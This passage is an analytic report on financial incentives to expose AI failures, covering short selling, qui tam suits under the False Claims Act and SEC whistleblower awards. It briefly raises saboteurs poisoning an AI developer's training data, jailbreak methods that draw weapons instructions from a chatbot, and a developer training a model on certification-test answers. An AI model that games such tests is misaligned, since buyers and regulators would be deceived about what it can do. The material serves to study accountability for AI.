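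But betting against those companies afterward would have lost money. Among firms with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and shorted the best-rated ones returned around 55 percent from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares, which a short seller who took the opposite side would have had to pay. To make money, a short seller needs evidence of a particular failure that the market has underestimated, not just a general belief that a company is careless with AI.

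### Short reports on companies that sell AI

Short sellers' reports on AI companies have often been about accounts and customers. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, an American short seller, accused the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) of accounting manipulation, undisclosed dealings with related companies and breaches of export controls. The shares barely moved at first, but fell 19 percent the next day when Supermicro delayed its annual report. In October its auditor, EY, resigned, saying it was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements, and the shares fell by about another third.

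In December 2024 a special committee of Supermicro's board announced that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management, and the shares jumped. The company filed its overdue accounts in February 2025. So Hindenburg could have made a good profit even though no one had established accounting fraud. A short seller who kept the position open until investigators reached a conclusion would have lost part of the gain.

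Culper Research, another short seller, had to wait longer for its bet against Nvidia to pay. In May 2026 it argued that Nvidia's sales to China had continued through illegal diversion of its chips and middlemen in Southeast Asia, although Nvidia claimed those sales had fallen to zero. Culper wrote "This is not a bet against AI" in its summary, which is reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*.

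Nvidia's shares rose 3 percent that day, according to *Nvidia Stock Draws Attention As Culper Research Takes Short Position* (Ashraf, 2026). In June, the Senate Banking Committee cited Culper's report in a letter to Nvidia. Culper's bet paid off after six months, according to *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026). By then, a scandal had broken over the ties of Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* describes how Culper's report had foreshadowed the scandal.

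On November 19 Hunterbrook, a newsroom with an affiliated investment fund, published a similar report on Nvidia's rival AMD. It alleged that a Chinese server maker on the US export blacklist had put at least six newer versions of AMD's startup firmware into its updates after the ban. AMD rejected the claims. Its shares closed down 7.72 percent, even though Hunterbrook conceded it could not prove an export violation (Faisal, 2026, *AMD Shares Plunge 8%*). The fall wiped out about $67 billion in market value, but Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, also attributes it to investors selling AMD to buy Anthropic and to a downturn in the wider market that day.

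None of these short sellers had to test an AI model. Wolfpack Research came closer in February 2024, when it published a report attacking Innodata, a company that prepares data for training AI. Wolfpack argued that Innodata's own AI platform was rudimentary software built by a handful of employees. The shares fell about 30 percent in a day. But Innodata's revenue nearly doubled that year as large technology companies bought more of its data work, and by December its shares had risen to more than four times their price after the report. Anyone who kept a short position open until then lost heavily, even if Wolfpack was right about the software.

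Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. In November 2022 the BBC reported on test documents obtained by IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment. In the test, which short sellers did not run, the scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misleading customers about what the scanner could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and imposed no fine. Evolv's shares fell about 40 percent in one day in October 2024, but that was after the company warned that its past financial statements were unreliable.

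### How share prices respond to AI failures

In the best-known case, from February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8 percent on February 8, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Anyone who had noticed the error early could have made a large profit by shorting the shares.

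The loss had other causes besides the mistake about astronomy. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with an AI chatbot on February 7, and Google's own event the next day disappointed investors. The error mattered because it seemed to confirm a fear that Google was falling behind in its main business. The shares recovered within two months.

Researchers have looked for a more general pattern with event studies, which compare a share's return around an incident with the return expected from the wider market's movements. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average, and more so at small firms and in recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and lastly fairness, where the victims are often people other than the paying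 customer.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss among American companies, 21 percent after adjusting for the market. But the sample had only five firms, so one bad case could account for much of the average, and a short seller shouldn't expect a typical failure to cause a loss that large.

Studies of hacking draw on many more cases, and they give reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, which covers 2012 to 2022, found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for incidents that cluster together and for the extra volatility that such events cause. Some companies lost a great deal, but a short seller who bet against every hacked company could not have counted on a profit.

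Some serious AI failures have had no visible effect on share prices. Microsoft's shares reached record highs in June 2025, the same month Aim Security disclosed a Copilot flaw that exposed users' internal data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and no customer was known to have been harmed. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot posted messages praising Hitler, but xAI was then a private company with no publicly traded shares to sell short.

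On the other hand, a share price can fall sharply without any failure. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a hypothetical scenario in which AI worked so well that it displaced white-collar workers and set off a financial crisis. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM fell 13 percent and several software companies named in the scenario lost more than 9 percent. The companies had done nothing wrong, but investors were worried about their future revenue. A short seller can make more money from a frightening story about future revenue than from careful proof that a system hurts people.

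### Harm that never reaches shareholders

In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. This threatened the outlets' income and press freedom in Turkey, but Alphabet had little to lose. Even a short seller with perfect evidence of the damage would have had no obvious reason to expect Alphabet's shares to fall.

Allmendinger and colleagues, who describe this case, tried to measure how often companies treat such harms as risks to investors. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They took the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after, and used language models to check whether the reports mentioned that type of risk. In half of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

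The filings covered the risk types behind 67 percent of system failures, such as wrong answers, breakdowns and security flaws, but only 2 percent of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The gap was too wide to be due to chance alone, and it persisted when the researchers compared different harms at the same company. They suggest that companies take a harm seriously when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates may be able to sue, but disinformation harms the public as a whole and rarely gives any one person a claim.

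Missing disclosures are only indirect evidence about share prices. Allmendinger and colleagues did not measure costs, so some companies may have hidden risks that could hurt their shareholders, which short sellers would want to find. A failure can also cost a company the size of Alphabet a lot of money and still be too small to matter to investors. But the split between system failures and social harms is consistent with shareholders not paying for most social harms.

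Fraud may not hurt the company financially, even when it severely harms identifiable victims. When criminals run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose their savings, but US law largely shields the platform from liability for what other people post. In 42 percent of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, the companies had not disclosed the risk before or after the incident.

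Government fines could make evidence of AI wrongdoing valuable to a short seller even if the victims never sued. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and evidence of such a use could lower a company's share price if investors expected a fine. But the short seller would be relying on the regulator as well as on his evidence. When Wirecard was accused of fraud, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new short positions in its shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of its critics.

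### Provoking a failure, or publishing a dangerous one

Short sellers could try to cause the harm they profit from. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder. Someone might similarly short an AI developer's shares and then poison its training data or break into its systems.

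Criminal law already forbids sabotaging an AI company to profit from a fall in its share price, but it can't deter people who expect to escape detection. Hacking has a weak average effect on share prices, which makes sabotage an unreliable way to earn money. It may be more profitable against small companies, whose shares fall further after an AI failure.

Coaxing a chatbot into bad behavior in a private test hurts nobody, but a short seller's report of the test can be misleading. Someone who asks a chatbot ten thousand questions will probably get a few terrible answers, and could publish only those. Investors can judge the result only if the short seller states how many attempts he made and lets someone independent repeat them.

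The closest precedent for publishing a dangerous flaw comes from medical devices. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer, and its pay depended partly on the profits from the trade. St. Jude's shares fell about 5 percent on the day Muddy Waters published. The company sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan disputed part of the evidence. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration confirmed that attackers could exploit weaknesses in the transmitter that communicates with the implants, and St. Jude released a fix.

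MedSec did not need to bet its own money, so the arrangement lets skilled testers without capital get paid. Critics objected that it put patients at risk by giving St. Jude no chance to repair the devices first. MedSec replied that the company had a record of neglecting security and would not otherwise have acted. Muddy Waters also withheld the technical details that an attacker would need.

A short seller who discovered how to make a chatbot give weapons instructions could do the same by publishing how often the method worked and giving the method itself only to the developer. But he would have a financial reason to delay telling the developer, because an early fix might leave investors with nothing to worry about. A short delay may do limited harm if the model runs on the developer's own servers, where engineers can often block a known method quickly. If people have already downloaded the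 model, the developer can't force them to install a fix, so publishing the method could do lasting damage.

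## Qui tam lawsuits under the False Claims Act

Unlike a short seller, a relator, who sues on the government's behalf, doesn't need money to bet or a share price that will fall. Her potential reward depends on how much the federal government lost, whether or not the company that cheated it has listed shares. Kwok (2011) explains in *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False Claims Act* that a relator's lawyer typically works for a share of the winnings and charges nothing if the case fails.

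### From the Civil War to 1986

Congress passed the Act in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union Army, and it promised relators half of whatever they recovered. The size of the reward also attracted people who had discovered nothing, and by the 1940s some were copying the government's criminal indictments into civil complaints to claim a share. In 1943 Congress barred suits that relied on information the government already had and cut the relator's share to at most 25 percent, or 10 percent if the government took over the case. Relators brought few suits over the next four decades, partly because the bar also excluded people who had discovered a fraud and reported it to officials before suing.

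Senator Charles Grassley led a revision of the False Claims Act in 1986, after a series of scandals over defense contracts. Congress raised damages from two to three times the government's loss, guaranteed most successful relators at least 15 percent, and barred employers from retaliating against them. Settlements and judgments under the Act since then total more than $85 billion.

### How a suit proceeds

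The relator files her complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it secret, even from the company she accuses. She gives a copy and her evidence to the Justice Department, which has 60 days to investigate. Judges routinely grant extensions, and Kwok put the average wait for the government's decision at 13 months.

The Act bars later suits over the same facts, so a relator who waits to gather more evidence may lose the reward to a colleague. But she also has a reason to wait, because her reward grows with the government's loss. Kwok describes a proposal that Congress has not adopted. It would discourage delay by paying up to 30 percent to a relator who files within two years of the first fraud and only 10 percent to one who files after four years or more.

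When the investigation ends, the government can join the case and take over most of the work. If it declines, the relator may continue alone but needs the government's consent to settle. Either way, whoever pursues the case has to show that the company made or caused a false claim for payment, that it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay.

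Suppose a contractor's fraud costs the government $10 million. The court triples that to $30 million. If the government joins the case, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If the government declines and she wins, she receives 25 to 30 percent, or $7.5 million to $9 million. The contractor also has to pay her legal fees.

The higher percentage compensates her for more work and more risk, but it can still be worth less on average. If she has an 80 percent chance of winning with the government's help, a 20 percent share is worth an average of $4.8 million. If she has a 30 percent chance on her own, a 27.5 percent share is worth about $2.5 million, and she may have to keep a lawyer interested for years.

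A court adds a civil penalty for each false claim, so when a fraud involves many small bills, the penalties can be about as large as the damages. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a judgment of about $31 million against a salesman who allegedly took part in a kickback scheme at a pharmacy. The judgment consisted of about $16.3 million in trebled damages and $14.7 million in penalties.

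### What two relators received from Kaiser

Few companies that settle pay three times the loss. Kaiser Permanente, a California-based health insurer and hospital group, settled one of the largest recent cases, which also shows how long a relator can wait.

Kaiser sells Medicare Advantage plans, private health insurance for which the federal government pays a fixed monthly sum per patient. The sum is higher for sicker patients, so every added diagnosis can bring the insurer more money. Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in medical coding, sued in August 2013. James Taylor, a Kaiser doctor, sued in October 2014. Both said that Kaiser was making its patients look sicker than they were.

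According to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not yet billed for, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits, sometimes more than a year afterward. It allegedly set targets for doctors and tied bonuses to meeting them. The government said this led to roughly half a million added diagnoses and about $1 billion in improper payments, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*.

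The government took almost eight years to decide whether to join the lawsuit against Kaiser. In the United States' *Notice of Partial Intervention* (2021), it joined the claims about diagnoses added after visits and declined to join the rest. Kaiser settled in January 2026 for $556 million without admitting wrongdoing, and called the case a dispute about how to interpret Medicare's rules. The relators' share was $95 million, or 17 percent of the settlement.

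If the government had proved a loss of $1 billion at trial, trebled damages would have been $3 billion, and the relators' share would have been at least $450 million. They received about a fifth of that, and the delay reduced its value further. At 5 percent interest a year, $95 million paid in January 2026 was worth about $52 million when Osinek filed. The award was still large, but she could not have known in 2013 that it would come, and she had to support herself without it for more than twelve years.

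### A record year, partly on paper

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports the largest annual total in the Act's history. Qui tam cases accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that total, and health care cases, a category that overlaps with qui tam, accounted for more than $5.7 billion. Relators filed 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before, while the government opened 401 investigations.

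Some of that money may never be paid, because the total includes two judgments that the defendants have appealed. One is for about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and the other is for $290 million against the pharmacy benefit manager CVS Caremark. In both cases, the relators continued the lawsuit after the government declined to join. The TAF Coalition, an advocacy group for whistleblowers, counts about $330 million in payments to relators that year, only 6.2 percent of the qui tam total. In *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, it attributes the low figure to the appeals, since relators get nothing until the courts have finished.

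The $330 million in awards comes to about $254,000 for each of the 1,297 suits filed that year. This is a rough guide, because the payments came from older cases, of which there were fewer, and one big case can make up much of a year's awards. But it suggests much better odds than tips to the SEC, where about one in 530 earns an award. One reason is that lawyers who expect to be paid only if they win turn away the weakest cases before they are filed.

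Many of the new relators never worked for the company they accuse. Data miners are people and firms that search public government data for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI. They have filed more than 45 percent of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's summary of the Justice Department's account. In April 2026 the department invited data miners to meet its fraud lawyers and explain how they check their results.

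Data miners' suits are particularly vulnerable because a company can ask the court to throw out a suit that repeats publicly disclosed information, unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds something important or the government objects to the dismissal. An outsider who tests an AI system herself would be in a better position, since the test results are new. But she would also need to know what the developer had promised the government, which is often in a contract she can't see.

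### How the government can end a suit

Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, a company running test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported violations of the trial's rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. In January 2021 she sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor, and later alleged that Pfizer had given the agency fabricated or manipulated data.

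The government declined to join the case, then stepped in to have it dismissed after Jackson had pursued it alone. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Circuit Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote that a relator may bring the suit but the claims still belong to the government. The court also rejected Jackson's claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her.

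Her allegations may have been wrong, and no court tried them. But the government may cite its own policy as a reason to end a case, which should worry anyone who finds an AI failure. An administration whose program depends on an AI system could make the same argument against a relator who says the system doesn't work.

Dismissals may also become more common. Paul Perkins, who helped revise the Justice Department's guidelines before leaving for a law firm that defends companies, told Bloomberg that the department will use its power to dismiss cases "more aggressively". According to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026), which carried the interview, the new guidelines also let companies petition for dismissal.

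Meanwhile, the department is trying to speed up some of the suits it favors. Since May 2026 it has aimed to review new complaints about fraud against state-run benefit programs within 60 days, and within 120 at most. It may then let the relator go ahead with a simple case worth less than $10 million instead of holding it for further investigation. Kaiser's relators would have gained a lot from a quick answer, but their case was large and complex, and it concerned a program that the federal government runs.

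### The constitutional challenge

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, brought a qui tam suit accusing her employer and related companies of Medicare fraud. The companies argued that Congress had no right to let her sue on behalf of the United States.

On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed with them and dismissed the case. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) explains that she relied on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States. A person is an officer if she holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Mizelle decided that relators meet both tests because they prosecute claims in the government's name, but nobody has appointed them.

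On appeal, the companies called relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters" who do work that belongs to the executive branch. Zafirov's lawyer answered that a relator can't use the government's resources or force it to do anything. The Justice Department defended the law mainly on the other half of the test, arguing that a relator has no continuing position. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* recounts these arguments.

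The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed the ruling on September 1, 2026. It reasoned that a relator's role ends with her case, that she receives at most one payment, and that her role does not pass to a successor as a public office would. It concluded that she has no continuing position and is therefore not an officer. Because an officer must both hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority, the judges did not decide whether she exercises such authority. Every other federal appeals court that has ruled on the constitutional question has also upheld the law.

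Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the district court to consider two further arguments. The Constitution gives executive power to the president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The companies say he can't do this if private people enforce federal law for their own profit. The government's power to take over a suit or end it, which is why Jackson lost her case, is a good answer to them, because the more easily officials can stop relators, the harder it is to argue that relators have taken power from the president.

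In 2023 Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett signaled that the Supreme Court should consider the question. The Court declined one opportunity to do so in May 2026. Janssen has raised the same challenge in its appeal, now in mediation, and so has a Texas medical practice whose appeal is pending before another court. If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act, but a relator could no longer bring a case. Someone who files today and waits as long as Osinek did runs the risk that the Court will rule against qui tam suits before her case ends, perhaps in the 2030s.

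### Software that inflates Medicare bills

The Act already covers the use of software to overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department did not say that Kaiser used AI to search patients' records, but a language model could do that job quickly and cheaply. The fraud would be the same, and the company would owe the money back whether the false diagnosis came from a clerk or a model.

In March 2026 another national insurer agreed to pay $117.7 million over a similar program. The government alleged that the insurer searched medical records for additional diagnoses and billed for the ones it found, but did not withdraw previously reported diagnoses that the same reviews showed were unsupported. If the government joined such a case, the relator who brought it would receive 15 to 25 percent of the settlement, or $17.7 million to $29.4 million.

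Automation may make this sort of fraud easier to prove. A company can hardly claim that it did not know about a coding error buried in millions of records if its own software flagged the error and someone set the software to report only the mistakes that had cost the company money. An engineer who can produce those settings has better evidence that the company knew than most whistleblowers have.

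### A program written to pass the test

Developers who never bill the government can also be liable. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells medical records software, paid $155 million to settle a qui tam case. Federal programs were paying doctors to adopt certified records software, and the government alleged that eClinicalWorks had cheated to get its certificate. The software was supposed to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company allegedly typed in only the 16 codes that the test required. According to the government, the company thereby caused doctors who claimed the federal payments to submit false claims without knowing it.

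The relator, Brendan Delaney, came across the software while working as a technician for New York City, which used it. He received about $30 million, or 19 percent of the recovery. The case did not involve AI, but a developer that trained a model on the answers to a certification test would be doing much the same thing. Delaney's position is also encouraging because it shows that a customer's employee can discover enough to win.

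### False certifications in federal contracts

Contractors often have to certify that they meet a standard, and a false certificate can make their bills false. LOGZONE, a defense contractor in Alabama, had given itself a perfect score of 110 for cybersecurity, but an independent audit in 2024 gave it a negative score. The company settled for $507,144 in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). A relator's share of 15 to 25 percent would be about $76,000 to $127,000, less than many engineers earn in a year.

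Relators receive more in larger cases. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, totaling over $52 million. In one, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines whose software had security flaws. The relator, a former manager, received $1.9 million. The government maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

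The most valuable time to report a dangerous AI flaw is before it hurts anyone. Short sellers usually have to wait until investors expect a loss. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue before the flaw causes harm, because the government has already suffered a loss when it pays for a secure product and receives an insecure one.

Selling a business doesn't always end its liability under the False Claims Act. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million settlement in which a buyer took on liability for a defense contractor's alleged failure to meet cybersecurity rules. A large developer that acquires a small AI contractor could likewise take on the contractor's liability, which would give a relator a defendant that can afford to pay.

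### AI that doesn't work as promised

The most direct use of the Act against an AI failure would be a suit over false claims about what a system can do. Opportunities for such suits are growing with the potential value of federal AI contracts, which *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) puts at about $356 million in fiscal 2022 and $4.6 billion in 2023. Fina and Suzor expect most cases to concern exaggerated accuracy, hidden bias or poor data security. They also point out several difficulties with this use of the Act, which is still largely untested.

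Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a model that screens benefit applications. The developer promised 95 percent accuracy on the agency's own files, but its internal tests showed 80 percent. If a model of that quality was worth $4 million, the government lost $6 million. Treble damages would be $18 million, and a relator whose case the government joined would receive $2.7 million to $4.5 million of that.

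The developer would probably say that accuracy depends on the data, that the model changed after the sale, or that nobody fully understands why it produces its answers. Fina and Suzor think such arguments could make it hard to prove that a developer knew its claims were false. In this example, the relator could use the internal tests to rebut most of them. Without those tests, the relator would have much less evidence, because the model the agency bought may no longer exist by the time of trial.

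Proving a lie may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement has to be material, meaning that it would have affected the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows about a problem and keeps paying, a court will tend to infer that the problem did not matter. Agencies expect AI systems to make some mistakes, so a developer could argue that its customer had accepted the risk. This argument is stronger if the developer made a vague promise, such as "highly accurate", than if the contract gave a specific figure.

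Developers can also blame the harm on the person who made the final decision, such as a caseworker who approved everything the model recommended. This defense should matter less when the relator alleges that the government overpaid for the model, since the overpayment happened before any caseworker used it.

### Failures that cost the Treasury little or nothing

A relator's reward grows with the government's loss, which can differ greatly from the harm done. In November 2023 patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a faulty algorithm, nH Predict, to cut off care for elderly members of Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. If the families are right, the harm is severe, but Medicare pays an insurer the same monthly sum whether it approves or refuses a patient's nursing care. Software that denies treatment therefore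 takes money mainly from patients, unlike software that invents illnesses, which takes it from the government. A relator could argue that the insurer had falsely promised to follow Medicare's coverage rules, but she would have to show that Medicare would have withheld payment.

The price of a contract can also be tiny. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies with their AI models for $1 for a year. If either had lied to get such a deal, damages of three times the government's payment would be $3. The court could add a civil penalty of less than $30,000 for each false claim, but with only one claim, the relator would receive less than $10,000, even if the whole government were using the model by then.

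The government loses no money when a chatbot gives a member of the public dangerous medical advice, or when a frontier developer drops a safety commitment it made only in a blog post, because nobody has submitted a false claim for federal funds.

Agencies could change this for the developers that sell to them by writing the developers' safety commitments into their contracts. The government has already used the Act to enforce contract terms on hiring and pay. In April 2026 IBM paid about $17 million, while denying liability, to settle allegations that it had broken anti-discrimination requirements in its federal contracts. If safety tests were also a contract term, a developer that secretly skipped them would risk paying treble damages. A relator would still have to show that the agency cared enough about those tests to have refused payment.

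Qui tam lawsuits don't help if the seller told the truth. The AI tool that slowed disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs could have been a terrible purchase without involving fraud. A relator has almost nothing to sue over when a vendor promises little, discloses the known defects and sells the system as experimental, even if the system then fails badly.

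## SEC whistleblower awards and what they reach at AI companies

The SEC's whistleblower program rewards people who expose violations of securities law, such as lies to investors. Unlike the False Claims Act, it covers companies that have never sold the government anything. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and later modeled a program for vehicle defects on it.

### The rules

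A whistleblower sends her information to the SEC on an official form, and the agency's staff decide whether to investigate. This is much cheaper than a lawsuit, but unlike a relator, she can't take the case to court herself if the staff decide not to investigate.

To earn an award, a whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or another authority asks her about the subject. Her information must come from her own knowledge or analysis, be new to the SEC, and lead to a successful case above the $1 million threshold. The award is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC actually collects. The SEC describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and won an award, but received no money because the agency had not yet collected any.

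The SEC presumes that a helpful whistleblower with a clean record should get the full 30 percent award if it would come to $5 million or less, which means sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. In larger cases, it weighs how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Taking part doesn't always rule out an award. This matters at AI companies, where the engineer with the best evidence may have helped build the system.

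A whistleblower can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, although she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. Anonymity can protect her better than a law against retaliation, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. It protects her less if only five people at the company have seen the test results she reports.

The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her boss doesn't have it. If she reports internally first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report.

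Compliance staff and internal auditors usually can't claim an award for what they learn on the job, unless they wait 120 days after reporting internally or meet another exception. This exclusion might cover someone whose main job is to check that an AI developer follows its own safety policy, but probably not a researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior.

Outsiders can also claim awards. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data company Nanex, analyzed trading data and found that the New York Stock Exchange was sending prices to customers of its private data feeds before it sent them to the public feed. The exchange paid a $5 million penalty in September 2012, and in January 2016 the SEC awarded Hunsader $750,000, or 15 percent of the penalty. Testing a chatbot from outside is similar work, but the tester would also have to show that the results contradict what the company told investors.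 To be eligible for an award, she would have to submit her findings to the SEC.

### Five years from tip to award

The SEC keeps most whistleblowers' names secret, so outsiders can rarely follow an award from the beginning. Eric Ben-Artzi, a risk analyst at Deutsche Bank, made his own case public. He concluded that the bank had overvalued a huge portfolio of derivatives during the financial crisis. The bank had valued the portfolio as if there were no risk that its trading partners would walk away from their obligations. He raised the problem internally and with the SEC, and the bank fired him in November 2011.

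In May 2015 Deutsche Bank paid $55 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. In 2016 the SEC awarded whistleblowers $16.5 million, the maximum 30 percent of that penalty, and Ben-Artzi's half was $8.25 million. He turned it down that August because the bank's shareholders, rather than its executives, had paid the penalty.

His case also shows that the size of an award can be only loosely related to the size of the wrongdoing. By the bank's own estimates, the risk it left out of its accounts was between $1.5 billion and $3.3 billion. The penalty was less than 4 percent of even the lower figure, so the maximum award was just over 1 percent of that figure.

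### The odds that a tip pays

The SEC's awards vary a lot from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) ranks that year's total as the third highest in the program's history, but the next year's total was less than a quarter as large. The last column of the table below shows all the money the SEC obtained orders for, whether or not a whistleblower was involved.

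| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awards | Average award | Money ordered in SEC cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million | $2.7 billion (adjusted) |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | $1.1 billion |

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, or roughly 560 for each person who received an award. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, and without those there were about 310 for each recipient.

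Even that ratio compares one year's tips with awards for much older ones. The SEC has to investigate a tip, win or settle the case, invite claims, decide them and collect the money. If most people who received awards in 2025 had waited five or six years, as Ben-Artzi did, they sent their tips around fiscal 2019 and 2020. The SEC received about 5,200 tips in 2019 and 6,900 in 2020, so about one tip in 110 to 145 would have earned an award. This estimate is rough, because waiting times differ and the SEC counts each member of a team separately. At odds of one in 110 and the average award for 2025, a tip would be worth about $11,000 on average.

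People who get as far as claiming an award have much better odds. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven succeeded. They could claim only because the SEC had already won a case with sanctions above $1 million. For an engineer with strong evidence, the main risk is that the SEC never brings a case.

The SEC also doesn't always pay awards in the year it grants them. In fiscal 2025, it awarded $60 million but paid out about $170 million, much of it for awards from earlier years.

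The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, but nearly 90 percent went to three of them, who received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. Fourteen others got less than $500,000 each. The $20 million award is probably the one for exposing alleged market manipulation that WFTV covered in *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026).

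Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" discourage senior executives from coming forward. An executive with a lot to lose needs a large reward, as the finder's calculation suggests. But the SEC awarded about $70 million to around 40 more people in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year. The average award for the whole year was almost twice that of 2025, so the low average in August was partly due to timing. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, still finds the agency stingier than it used to be but thinks it strongly supports the program.

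There had been signs of a recovery. During fiscal 2025, SEC staff recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions, many of which could become final the following year. In Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw reason for "cautious optimism." He is now a partner at that firm, which represents whistleblowers.

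The longer-term outlook is worse, because awards depend on how much the SEC collects. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the agency brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, and the money ordered fell to about $1.1 billion. Even if a whistleblower had started every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the maximum rate would total about $330 million. The real figure will be much smaller, since many cases begin without a tip. The SEC's leaders say they don't judge their work by enforcement totals.

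### What AI-washing cases pay

Many of the SEC's AI-washing cases, like those against Delphia and Global Predictions, have led to penalties below the $1 million threshold for awards. In October 2024 the investment firm Rimar Capital and two individuals agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties over claims about AI trading. Presto Automation paid no penalty after the SEC found in January 2025 that it had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders. The company had claimed that the product removed the need for human order takers, when most orders still needed human help.

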